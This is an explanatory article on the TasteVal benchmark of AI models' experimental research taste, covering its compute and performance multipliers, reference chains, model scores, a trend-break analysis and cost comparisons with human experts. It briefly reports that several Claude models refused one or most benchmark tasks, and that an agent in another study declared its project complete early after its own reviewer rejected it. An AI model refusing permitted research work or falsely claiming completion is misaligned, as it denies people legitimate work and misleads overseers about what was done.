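In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert baseline finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2, regardless of what it does after hour 20.

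The comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse, because that is the highest score both runs reached. It can't use the model's final score of 1.5, because the expert never reached it and nobody knows how long the expert would have taken to do so.

Often the model does worse than the experts. If it finishes at 0.6 after 40 GPU hours and the expert baseline passed 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed an estimated 2.8 GPU hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

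The weaker run always counts as having taken its whole budget, even if it reached its final score much sooner. Otherwise, a run could get a high multiplier by getting stuck early. For example, suppose a model reaches 0.5 after 3 hours and never improves, while an expert also reaches 0.5 after 3 hours but goes on to reach 1. Counting only the model's first 3 hours would give it a multiplier of 1, as if it had equaled the expert. Counting its full 40-hour budget gives it a multiplier of 3/40, or 0.075.

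The rule creates a jump in the score when two runs are almost equal. If both follow the same curve and stop improving at hour 30, a model that finishes slightly above the expert gets 40/30, or 1.33, and one that finishes slightly below gets 30/40, or 0.75. These errors should roughly cancel over many runs, so the main effect is to make the scores of single runs noisier.

The times come from a curve of each run's test score. The curve follows the submission with the best validation score so far, until the Researcher produces the submission that it will later mark as official. From then on, the curve stays flat at the official submission's test score. A submission with a high test score therefore doesn't count if the Researcher never selected it. The curve can fall when a new submission does better than the last on the validation data but worse on the test data.

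### What a multiplier of 2.3 means

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 means it would typically need about 17 GPU hours (40/2.3) to get as far as the expert baseline gets in 40. The multiplier is an average over very different tasks.

The saving is in time, not necessarily in hardware. A company might run 100 experiments at once, study the results, and then plan the next 100. If it lost half its chips, it could run only 50 experiments per round, but it would have just as many rounds to learn from. TasteVal gives a Researcher one experiment per round, so it measures how much a Researcher gets out of each round. A model that needs half as many rounds as an expert may not be able to choose 50 experiments that together are as useful as the expert's 100.

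Jaffe and Sherburn make this distinction themselves, but they also write that doubling a Researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling the physical compute available for experiments. Both statements hold if the extra compute halves the time every experiment takes, as a chip twice as fast would, but not if it is a second chip of the same kind.

### Averaging the runs

Each model has up to 48 run multipliers, from six runs on each of eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn combine them with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. They first average the runs within each task this way, then the eight results.

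A geometric mean suits ratios better than an ordinary average. If a model is twice as efficient as the experts on one task and half as efficient on another, it is reasonable to call them equal overall. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, but the ordinary average is 1.25. The experts' ordinary average relative to the model would also be 1.25, so each would appear to be better than the other.

The geometric mean also limits the influence of extreme results, which matters because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a model equals the experts on seven tasks and is 100 times as efficient on the eighth. The ordinary average would be about 13.4, while the geometric mean is about 1.8. A model that was 1.8 times as efficient on every task would get the same geometric mean, so the number doesn't show how efficiency varies across tasks.

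### The performance multiplier

The performance multiplier uses only the rescaled score of each run's official submission. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each run, s = the rescaled score. If s is negative, replace it with 0.
2. For each task, v = the ordinary average of s over the runs. If v is below 0.01, replace it with 0.01.
3. For the model, m = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T)^(1/T), the geometric mean over its T tasks.

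Here is an invented model with three tasks and two runs at each:

| Task | Rescaled scores | After step 1 | Task result (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 and −0.3 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.1 and −0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 |

The performance multiplier is the cube root of 1.00 × 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.14. Without the floor of 0.01, Task C's zero would make the multiplier zero, however well the model did on the other tasks. The ordinary average within a task serves a similar purpose, because with a geometric mean one failed run would outweigh five good ones.

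The floor of 0.01 is somewhat arbitrary and matters mostly for weak models. With eight tasks, a model that matches the experts on seven and fails completely on one scores 0.56. A floor of 0.001 would lower that to 0.42.

A model's score depends partly on how weak a naive baseline the task's designers chose. In the nine-language example, a model with a loss of 3.9 scored 1.1 because the naive baseline had a loss of 5.0 and the best expert had a loss of 4.0. With a naive baseline loss of 9.0, the same model would have scored 1.02, because its 0.1 lead over the expert would be a smaller part of the total improvement. Opus 5.5's performance multiplier of 1.14 therefore also depends partly on the designers' choice of baseline.

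The compute multiplier largely avoids this problem. Finding when a run first reached a score only requires knowing whether each submission was better or worse than that score, not by how much. Rescaling the scores therefore doesn't change the result, as long as the submissions stay in the same order.

### Why a small lead can become a large multiplier

Opus 5.5 can be 2.3 times as efficient as the experts with final results only 14% better because learning curves typically flatten. Early experiments bring large gains, such as removing the worst spam, but later ones bring less and less. Once the curve is nearly flat, even a small gain takes a long time.

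The table shows two invented curves, with the model always 0.04 ahead of the expert. The last column gives the compute multiplier if both runs had ended at that point, assuming steady progress between rows.

| GPU hours | Expert's score | Model's score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.00 |

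After 10 hours, the expert is improving so fast that they would soon make up a gap of 0.04, and a lead of that size is worth little. The expert gains only 0.04 between hours 20 and 40, so the same lead at hour 20 is worth 20 hours of work, and the multiplier is 2. A model that was always 0.04 behind would finish at 0.96, a score the expert reached after 20 hours, and get a multiplier of 0.5.

The compute multiplier still measures a real saving on a busy cluster, since a company that wanted the expert's result could have it in half the time. But "twice the taste" may describe a difference in results that few people would notice. Because that difference is so small, the multiplier is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the model's lead had been 0.02 throughout, it would have reached a score of 1 after 30 hours, for a multiplier of 1.33 instead of 2. The 0.02 difference between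 that lead and the actual one could be luck. This sensitivity probably helps explain why the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is much wider for its compute multiplier (1.15 to 4.37) than for its performance multiplier (1.01 to 1.31).

A model's lead in score may not stay constant in real runs. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results for smaller budgets, Opus 5.5's multiplier hardly changed from 10 hours onwards, whereas the multiplier in the table nearly doubles. This suggests that Opus 5.5's lead was larger early on and shrank as the curves flattened.

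### A chain of three references

Comparison with the expert baseline works well only for models of roughly human ability. Suppose the experts' first submission on a task came after 2 GPU hours and scored 0.4. A model with a final score of 0.3 and a much worse one with a final score of 0.1 both get 2/40, or 0.05, because the experts' curve has no earlier point to compare them with.

A similar problem affects very strong models. Two models that reach the experts' best score after 10 hours both get a multiplier of 4, even if one finishes at 1.1 and the other at 3.

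Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0 (at its maximum reasoning setting). They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as if they were released on the same date as Opus 4.8. So results for GPT-4o are at first in GPT-4 units, and results for recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 are in Opus 5.0 units. To convert all results to expert units, they need to know how efficient the references are relative to each other.

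They estimate this from models that two neighbouring references can both measure. A model qualifies if its average multiplier is between 0.05 and 3 against each of the two, a range in which neither comparison should break down. Here is an invented example for one task:

| Model | Multiplier against the experts | Multiplier against Opus 5.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

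Model A is half as efficient as the experts and 0.4 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, which implies that Opus 5.0 is 1.25 times as efficient as the experts. Model B's results imply a ratio of 1.8. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.5. If a new model is 1.6 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 on this task, its multiplier in expert units is 1.6 × 1.5, or 2.4.

Models A and B give different ratios because they finished at different scores, and Opus 5.0's advantage over the experts was larger at the higher score. The method assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. It lets the ratio differ between tasks, and the ratio varies by up to a factor of nine. The confidence intervals include the uncertainty in these ratios but treat the choice of connecting models as fixed.

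Each reference's curve combines all its runs at a task by taking, for every score, the least GPU time that any run needed to reach it. The expert baseline likewise uses the fastest expert at each score. A typical run by Opus 5.0 is therefore less efficient than the Opus 5.0 reference, which uses the fastest of six runs at each score. This shouldn't put newer models at a disadvantage, because the models that connect the two references are measured against the same curve. If the curve halves their multipliers against Opus 5.0, it also doubles the ratio used for the conversion.

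The link between GPT-4 and the experts is probably the weakest. GPT-4's multiplier is 0.03, so the experts seem to be about 30 times as efficient as GPT-4. With a gap of that size, a model has to be at least 1.5 times as efficient as GPT-4 to reach 0.05 against the experts, and it can't be more than 3 times as efficient as GPT-4. Few models are likely to fall in that range. An error in this link would shift the results of the oldest models but not that of Opus 5.5, whose conversion goes only through Opus 5.0.

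The main findings don't seem to depend much on the chain. Comparing every model directly with the experts, chaining through every model instead of three references, or changing the range of 0.05 to 3 had little effect on the multiplier's recent growth rate.

### Measures they rejected

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure the score in effective compute, so that forecasters could use it directly. They also wanted old models' scores to stay the same when new models come out, and the scale to keep working when models get much better. Adding a new reference at the top of the chain can extend the scale.

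One alternative was item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of results to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Applied to TasteVal, it could rank very weak and very strong models on one scale without a chain. But an ability of 1.7 doesn't correspond to any amount of GPU time. In its standard form, the method also re-estimates everything when new results arrive, so GPT-4's score could change when someone tests a model released three years later.

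TasteVal also rejects a time horizon, which describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, usually measured by how long they take a person. This works when a task has a clear end, like fixing a bug. Nobody completes the nine-language task, because a better selection of text could always lower the loss further. Someone would have to decide what loss counts as success, and the time horizon would depend on that decision. It would also require human results for tasks of many lengths, but TasteVal has only one expert baseline per task. Finally, a time horizon would show which tasks a model had completed, but not how much computing they took.

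The chain may not fully have all three properties, because old scores stay exactly the same only if the set of connecting models is also frozen. If a future model fell within the range for two references and joined the set, the ratio between those references would shift slightly, and so would every score that depends on it.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "effective compute" to describe progress between two models. It is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model with the algorithms available when the older one was built. TasteVal applies the same idea to research, expressing better judgement as the extra GPU time that would have been needed without it. But this GPU time is spent on experiments, so doubling it doesn't make the next model equivalent to one trained with twice the compute. To use TasteVal's number,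 forecasters also need their own estimate of how much a laboratory's models improve when it can do more experiments.

### What the number depends on

Jaffe and Sherburn state that Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 depends on the tasks, the budget, the Coder and the skill of the experts, and that changing any of these could also change the rate of growth.

The choice of tasks probably matters most. With eight tasks, replacing one where a model equals the experts with one where it is ten times as efficient as they are would raise its overall multiplier by a third. A benchmark with only tasks like the nine-language one could give a very different result from one with only vision tasks.

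The budget affects how flat the curves are when the runs end, and so how much a given lead is worth, but it has little effect on the order of the models. If every run stops after 5 hours, the rank correlation with the 40-hour order is 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order), and from 10 hours onwards it is at least 0.97. Whether the order would also stay similar at 400 hours is unknown.

A better Coder would help every Researcher, but not necessarily equally. Suppose it wrote programs that trained models twice as fast, so that every Researcher could run twice as many experiments in 40 GPU hours. A Researcher that still had good ideas after its 24th experiment would gain a lot, while one that had run out after its fifth would gain almost nothing, and its multiplier would fall because its rivals had improved.

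The choice of experts has the most predictable effect. If a stronger group had needed half as much GPU time to reach every score, every model's multiplier would be about half as large. The ratios between models would stay the same, and so would the doubling time of the leading models' multiplier. This is one reason to trust comparisons between models more than comparisons between a model and people. It would hold less well if the stronger experts were faster only at the start or only at the end, because the multipliers of models that finish at different scores would then shrink by different factors.

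## What did the models score, and how fast are scores rising?

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, running each model six times on each task. The table gives results for eleven of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Developer | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
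| o1 | OpenAI | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 (0.42–1.09) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| *Human experts (best per task)* | | *1.00* | *1.00* |
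| Claude Opus 5.0 | Anthropic | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, based on unrounded values. Four models have a multiplier above 1, but Opus 5.5 is the only one whose whole interval is above 1 in the standard setup. Fable 5.1's interval ranges from 25% less efficient than the experts to almost four times as efficient. Opus 5.0's whole interval is also above 1 in the side experiment that made it think for longer.

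GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored clearly below the experts, with the upper end of its interval at 0.54. Opus 5.5, released less than ten months later, scored clearly above them. But newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 0.21, slightly below GPT-5.2, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

Two models from Chinese companies did fairly well. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 scored 0.59, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 0.45. None of the 20 models is from Google, so the results leave out one of the leading companies.

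The paper's full results also include two models outside the 20, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, which both scored 0.01. They also list Opus 5.0 at extra settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. It scored 0.58 at the low setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so the setting can more than double a model's score. Most of the recent models ran at their maximum. The results therefore show roughly what each model could do with extensive reasoning, and a company using a lower setting should expect weaker performance.

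### Refusals

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so their scores presumably come from the other seven. This makes comparisons with models that attempted all eight a little less fair, because the refused task may have been unusually easy or hard for AI.

Only an extreme result on that task would have erased Opus 5.5's lead over the experts. If the model had merely matched them there, its overall multiplier would be about 2.07. If it had been a tenth as efficient as the experts, the multiplier would still be about 1.55. However, the lower end of the confidence interval is only 1.15, and a result that poor could easily have pushed it below 1.

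Jaffe and Sherburn didn't evaluate Claude Fable 5.0 because it refused on most of the tasks. The results are therefore missing a leading model, and nobody knows whether it would have scored above or below the trend.

### Two growth rates

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 54 months) until GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The earlier rate is very uncertain, but the two intervals don't overlap.

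Doubling every 14 months means growing by about 80% a year, and doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold a year. Because growth compounds, the uncertainty in the doubling time makes a large difference over a full year. The multiplier would grow about fivefold with a doubling time of 5.0 months and about 130-fold with one of 1.7 months.

The performance multiplier rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8). Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant change in its pace. A small gain late in a run can equal many GPU hours of work, so efficiency can improve quickly even when final results improve slowly.

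### How they tested for a break

On a plot of each model's compute multiplier against its release date, with every doubling given the same height, the points lie above the best straight line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle. You would expect this pattern if growth had been slow and then become fast. If the doubling time had never changed, the points would lie close to the line.

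Two separate lines, one for the models before GPT-5.2 and one for GPT-5.2 and later, fit much better. The single line accounts for 82% of the variation in the scores on this scale, and the two lines account for 96%. But two lines can always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to follow the points. A Chow test measures whether the improvement is larger than that extra freedom would explain:

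F = ((E₁ − E₂) / 2) / (E₂ / 13)

Here E₁ is the squared error left with one line, and E₂ is the squared error left with two. The 2 is there because a second line adds two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. The 13 is the 17 models in the analysis minus the four adjustable numbers of the two lines. One line leaves 18% of the variation unexplained and two lines leave 4%, so F is about 23, or 26.5 with unrounded figures.

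Jaffe and Sherburn chose the date of the break by trying every release date that left at least three models on each side, about a dozen dates, and keeping the one with the largest F. Trying that many dates can produce a large F by luck. To measure how often it would, they generated 3,000 artificial histories in which the pace never changed. Each one followed the single line, with random scatter taken from the real models' distances from that line. They ran the same search on each history, and fewer than one in 1,000 produced an F as large as the real one.

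This is strong evidence against a constant pace, but weaker evidence of a sudden change. A curve that steepens gradually would also put the points above a straight line at both ends and below it in the middle, and the test doesn't compare such a curve with two straight lines. The test also treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others'. Successive versions of Claude Opus probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so the 17 models may provide less information than 17 unrelated ones would, and the chance of a fluke is probably somewhat higher than one in 1,000.

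The same search also picked December 11, 2025 for the performance multiplier, but with an F of only 7.2. About 12% of the artificial histories produced an F at least that high (p = 0.12), so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line. This doesn't rule out a modest acceleration in final results, which could be too small to detect with 17 models.

### When the pace changed, and why

The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time, it fell on December 11, 2025 in 48% of the samples. In another 20% it fell at the release of GPT-5.4, and in most of the rest at Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5. These are neighbouring releases, so it is safer to place the break around the turn of the year or a few months later than on a single day. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months already allows for this uncertainty,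 and fixing the date would narrow it to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

A general speed-up in AI progress doesn't fully explain the change in TasteVal scores. This can be tested by replacing release date with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. If taste had only kept pace with general ability, the number of ECI points per doubling would have stayed the same. It fell from 15.7 to 4.6, again with a break at GPT-5.2 (p = 0.003).

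Part of that change may come from how the compute multiplier works. Because learning curves flatten, a small gain in final score raises the multiplier much more for a model close to the experts' best score than for a weak one. The compute multiplier could therefore rise faster as models approached the experts, even if their final scores kept rising steadily. That would also fit with the break in the performance multiplier being less certain.

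Other evidence also suggests that progress has sped up, but by a smaller factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The growth rate of TasteVal scores rose by a factor of nearly five. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that progress in all AI research abilities sped up as much as progress on TasteVal did.

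METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when TasteVal's break occurs. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the break as the moment when AI began to speed up its own development.

### What the sensitivity checks found

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis, changing one choice at a time, to see whether the three-month doubling time depended on any of them. The median doubling time across resamples stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every version. In the original analysis, that median was 2.7 months, slightly below the 3.0 months estimated from the actual data.

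Leaving out the two newest models raised the doubling time to 3.0 months. The break still appeared in 82% of the samples, compared with at least 91% in every other version. The recent growth therefore doesn't come only from one or two exceptional models at the end.

Another version required the two lines to meet at the break. In the main analysis they don't have to, so part of the improvement can show up as a jump. The scores show some sign of a jump, since GPT-5.2 has more than twice the multiplier of Opus 4.5, which came out only weeks before. When the lines have to meet, the later one has to climb more steeply, and the doubling time falls to 2.5 months. The fast growth since December therefore doesn't depend on that one jump.

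The budget had a larger effect. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the scores for smaller budgets, the doubling time lengthened as the budget shrank. It stayed within the original interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for budgets of 10 hours or more, but was presumably above that interval at 5 hours.

Fable 5.1's multiplier, like Opus 5.5's, hardly changed from 10 hours onwards, staying between 1.6 and 2.0. The slower growth at short budgets must therefore come mainly from weaker models scoring higher, which narrows the gap between them and the best models. This makes sense if weaker models run out of useful ideas early, because a 10-hour limit removes the 30 hours in which the experts would have improved more than those models.

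The performance multiplier's doubling time moved in the opposite direction, falling from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 11.6 at 10 hours and 10.5 at 5 hours. The gap between the two growth rates is therefore smaller on short budgets. It might be larger on budgets of several hundred hours, but nobody has tested that. The "every three months" figure is best understood as a result for runs of about 40 GPU hours.

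### Why the trend is more certain than the scores

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any particular model's score. The interval for Opus 5.5 spans almost a factor of four, but errors in different models' scores tend to go in the same direction, so they affect the trend calculated from those scores less.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. An older model is a tenth as efficient as the experts on task A and equally efficient on task B. A newer model scores 0.8 on A and 8 on B, where 1 means as efficient as the experts. The newer model's overall score is very uncertain because it would be 0.8 if the benchmark had only tasks like A and 8 if it had only tasks like B. But the newer model is eight times as efficient as the older one on both tasks, so the measured improvement would be three doublings either way.

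Real models don't improve by the same factor on every task, so the doubling time still has an interval. But much of the uncertainty about the choice of tasks cancels out in comparisons between models, so two models can differ reliably even if their intervals in the table overlap.

The trend is also uncertain because it covers few models and a short time. Only six of the 17 models in the analysis came out before the break. The other 11, from GPT-5.2 onwards, span less than ten months and about three doublings. The analysis leaves out GLM 5.3 and the two Kimi models because they weren't at the frontier. The confidence interval accounts for variation in tasks and runs, but not in the list of models. The estimate would also have changed if companies had released other models, or released them at other times.

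All 17 models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models alone show much the same pattern as the full set, which suggests that the break isn't mainly due to the changing mix of companies. Five of the six early models are OpenAI's, while six of the 11 later ones are Anthropic's. The Coder is also an Anthropic model, so the break could still partly reflect Claude models working well with another Claude. Among OpenAI's models, the compute multiplier doubled twice between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are just over two years apart. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra it rose from 0.28 to 1.60, about two and a half doublings in less than ten months, or at least one every four months. These rates are rough because they come from only four scores.

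### Models released since

No TasteVal scores seem to have appeared for the leading models released after the paper, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, on November 9, a month after TasteVal (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The review has a heading for METR's evaluation but none for TasteVal.

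That evaluation gives some reason to expect a higher score. METR (2026) considers Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, as TasteVal's are. It bases this mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. But neither result separates experimental taste from coding and other skills.

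If the trend has continued, a leading model released three months after Opus 5.5 should have a compute multiplier of about 4.6, or between 3.5 and 7.8 given the uncertainty in the doubling time. Individual models scatter around the trend line, so one result outside that range would be only weak evidence of a change, but several leading models in a row near 2.3 would mean that growth had slowed.

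## What does an attempt cost, and is the comparison with experts fair?

On average, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. For both figures, Jaffe and Sherburn added the charges for all the AI agents involved, including the Coder, to the cost of GPU time at $2.50 an hour. For experts, they also counted pay at $119 an hour.

### The parts of each bill

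Forty GPU hours at $2.50 cost $100, whoever is directing the experiments. The median expert worked for 67 hours, which comes to about $7,970 in pay. A rough reconstruction looks like this:

| | Opus 5.5 | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | $100 | $100 |
| Pay for 67 hours | none | about $7,970 |
| Remainder | about $182 | about $1,050 |
| Average total | $282 | $9,123 |

For Opus 5.5, the remainder is the cost of the AI agents, but the agents can't account for all of the experts' remainder. When Opus 4.8 was the Researcher, all the agents together, including the Researcher, cost $190 per run. The experts ran more experiments than the models did, so their Coder probably cost more, but $1,000 seems implausible.

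More likely, the table mixes a median with a mean. A few slow experts would raise the mean hours without changing the median, and each extra hour adds $119. The total may also include the paid literature review. At 4 to 16 hours, the review would have cost about $480 to $1,900 per expert, so it could account for the whole gap. If the total leaves it out, an expert actually cost somewhat more than $9,123.

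The $9,123 is also an average over all the experts, whereas the expert baseline uses only the best attempt at each task. Finding that attempt took three attempts per task on average, which together cost about $27,400. A run by Opus 5.5 cost about a hundredth of that. A company that already knew which of its researchers was best at a problem would pay for only one attempt, so the right ratio depends on how well the company can pick the best researcher in advance.

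### What the comparison leaves out

The rate of $119 an hour is probably low for a leading AI company. METR (2026) used $150 an hour in a July study of what AI agents and people achieve for the same money. That rate matches a salary of $300,000 a year, which METR considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. At $150 an hour, 67 hours of work would cost about $2,080 more, and the ratio would rise to about 40.

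Other omissions favour the models. Somebody has to turn a vague research question into a problem with clean data, clear rules and a fast scoring script, and the TasteVal tasks took an estimated average of 30 hours each to build. At $119 an hour, that is about $3,570, more than 12 times the cost of a run. If a company had to do the same work for every new problem and then made one attempt, the total would be about $3,850 with Opus 5.5 and $12,700 with an expert, so using an expert would cost 3.3 times as much instead of 32 times. This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because an expert could start from a looser description and a company could reuse a task for many attempts.

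Supervision has a similar effect. If a researcher spent five hours checking a model's work before anyone relied on it, the check would cost $595, about twice as much as the run. The model would still be cheaper by a factor of ten, but most of the cost would then be human time, so making the model cheaper would hardly matter.

TasteVal also simplifies the cost of GPU time by counting only the hours when the chip is busy, which makes sense if other people can use it in between. An expert who reserved a chip for two weeks would pay for all 336 hours, or $840, even if the chip sat idle overnight.

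The cost of running the model could still fall. At each step, a Researcher rereads the history of its run, which can be up to 200,000 tokens of mostly unchanged text. With prompt caching, the AI provider stores its processed version of that text and charges much less to reuse it. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to the scaffold to improve its use of caching, and the Researcher's charges fell about fivefold with no difference in measured performance.

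They give this as an example of a possible further saving, so the $282 presumably doesn't include it. The total would fall by less than a factor of five, because caching the Researcher's history doesn't reduce the GPU bill or the Coder's costs. Even if the whole $182 had gone to the Researcher, a run would still cost about $136.

### Why larger experiments shrink the ratio

GPU time costs the same $100 for the model and the expert, and this is about 1% of the expert's total cost. Experiments at a leading AI company can need hundreds or thousands of chips. The table shows what would happen if every experiment used more GPUs while all other costs stayed the same. The last column assumes that the model stops once it has matched the expert, after using 1/2.3 of the GPU hours.

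| GPUs per experiment | GPU bill for 40 hours | Expert's cost relative to the model's, full budget | The same, if the model stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 32 | 40 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 100 | $10,000 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

With 1,000 GPUs, an expert's pay is less than a tenth of the bill, so nearly all the remaining advantage comes from needing fewer GPU hours. The larger the experiment, the more the savings depend on experimental taste rather than on the low price of AI labour. The compute multiplier is therefore a better guide than the cost ratio to what a large laboratory could save, if the multiplier holds at that scale, which nobody has tested. If the multiplier were 1.15, the lower end of its confidence interval, the 2.5 in the last row would be about 1.25.

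It is hard to find out what share of a real laboratory's budget goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that one group has used public filings to estimate what several laboratories spend on research computing, but not how that spending changes over time. The evidence on how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing is also inconclusive. As one easy remedy, the paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

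### Paying a model to think longer

Since a run costs so little, Jaffe and Sherburn argue that TasteVal may understate what models could do with an expert's budget. The GPU limit stops a model from running more experiments, but the model could spend the extra money on more reasoning.

The results for Opus 5.0 suggest that more reasoning effort helps. Its compute multiplier more than doubled between low and maximum effort, but its final results improved less, with the performance multiplier rising from 0.92 to 1.11.

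Jaffe and Sherburn then went beyond the maximum setting with ReAct-Super-Think, the scaffold that makes a Researcher keep thinking between experiments. On the six tasks in this comparison, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its ordinary maximum (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18), and the total cost rose by 53%. The gain is equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress at the recent pace, but the interval includes 1, so there may have been no gain.

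The extra thinking changed how the model worked. It searched the literature much more widely, often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and listed in advance the conditions for stopping an experiment. In the nine-language task, a Researcher might predict that a stricter spam filter will lower the German loss by 0.05, and decide to cancel the run if, halfway through training, the loss is no better than before.

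The number of experiments hardly changed, at about 23 per run, but the model cancelled 3.4 of them on average, compared with 1.25 at the ordinary maximum. Stopping a bad experiment early frees GPU time for a better one, so this may explain part of the gain. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test the habits separately, so the wider reading may account for most of it.

The extra thinking saves money overall only if the GPU bill would otherwise exceed about $500. Super-Think cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, which suggests about $400 per run, or roughly $140 more than Opus 5.0 at its ordinary maximum. Being 1.38 times as efficient means needing about 28% fewer GPU hours for the same result. On a single H100, that saves $28, a fifth of the extra $140. With 100 GPUs, it would save about $2,800 for the same $140.

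The newer Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5.0 with Super-Think (the difference was not statistically significant) and cost less. Nobody has tried Super-Think with Opus 5.5. Even $400 is less than a twentieth of what an expert cost, so it is still unknown how a model would perform with an expert's full budget.

Models also don't always spend the money they are given. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents spent less than half of their budget for AI services. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. TasteVal prevents this kind of early stop by requiring a Researcher to use all its GPU hours, but that rule doesn't make a model think hard between experiments.

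Across agents, success has little connection to the amount of compute used. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents 1,000 GPU hours each to train a language model, and people rated the resulting models. The correlation between GPU hours used and rating was −0.21, which with only ten agents is indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000.

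*ASI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on scientific research. The highest score on one version of its tasks came from a system that cost about $1,550 per run, but other systems got similar scores to each other at very different prices. Neither result shows that spending more on a given agent is wasteful, because a good agent may need less money. The Opus 5.0 tests are better evidence on that point because they vary the amount of thinking while keeping the model the same.

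### Running a model several times

Another way to spend more is to start several runs and keep the one with the best validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this on six tasks with one, two and three runs, and recorded the chosen run's multiplier on the test data. They plot the results against the total cost of all the runs but don't discuss the size of the gain.

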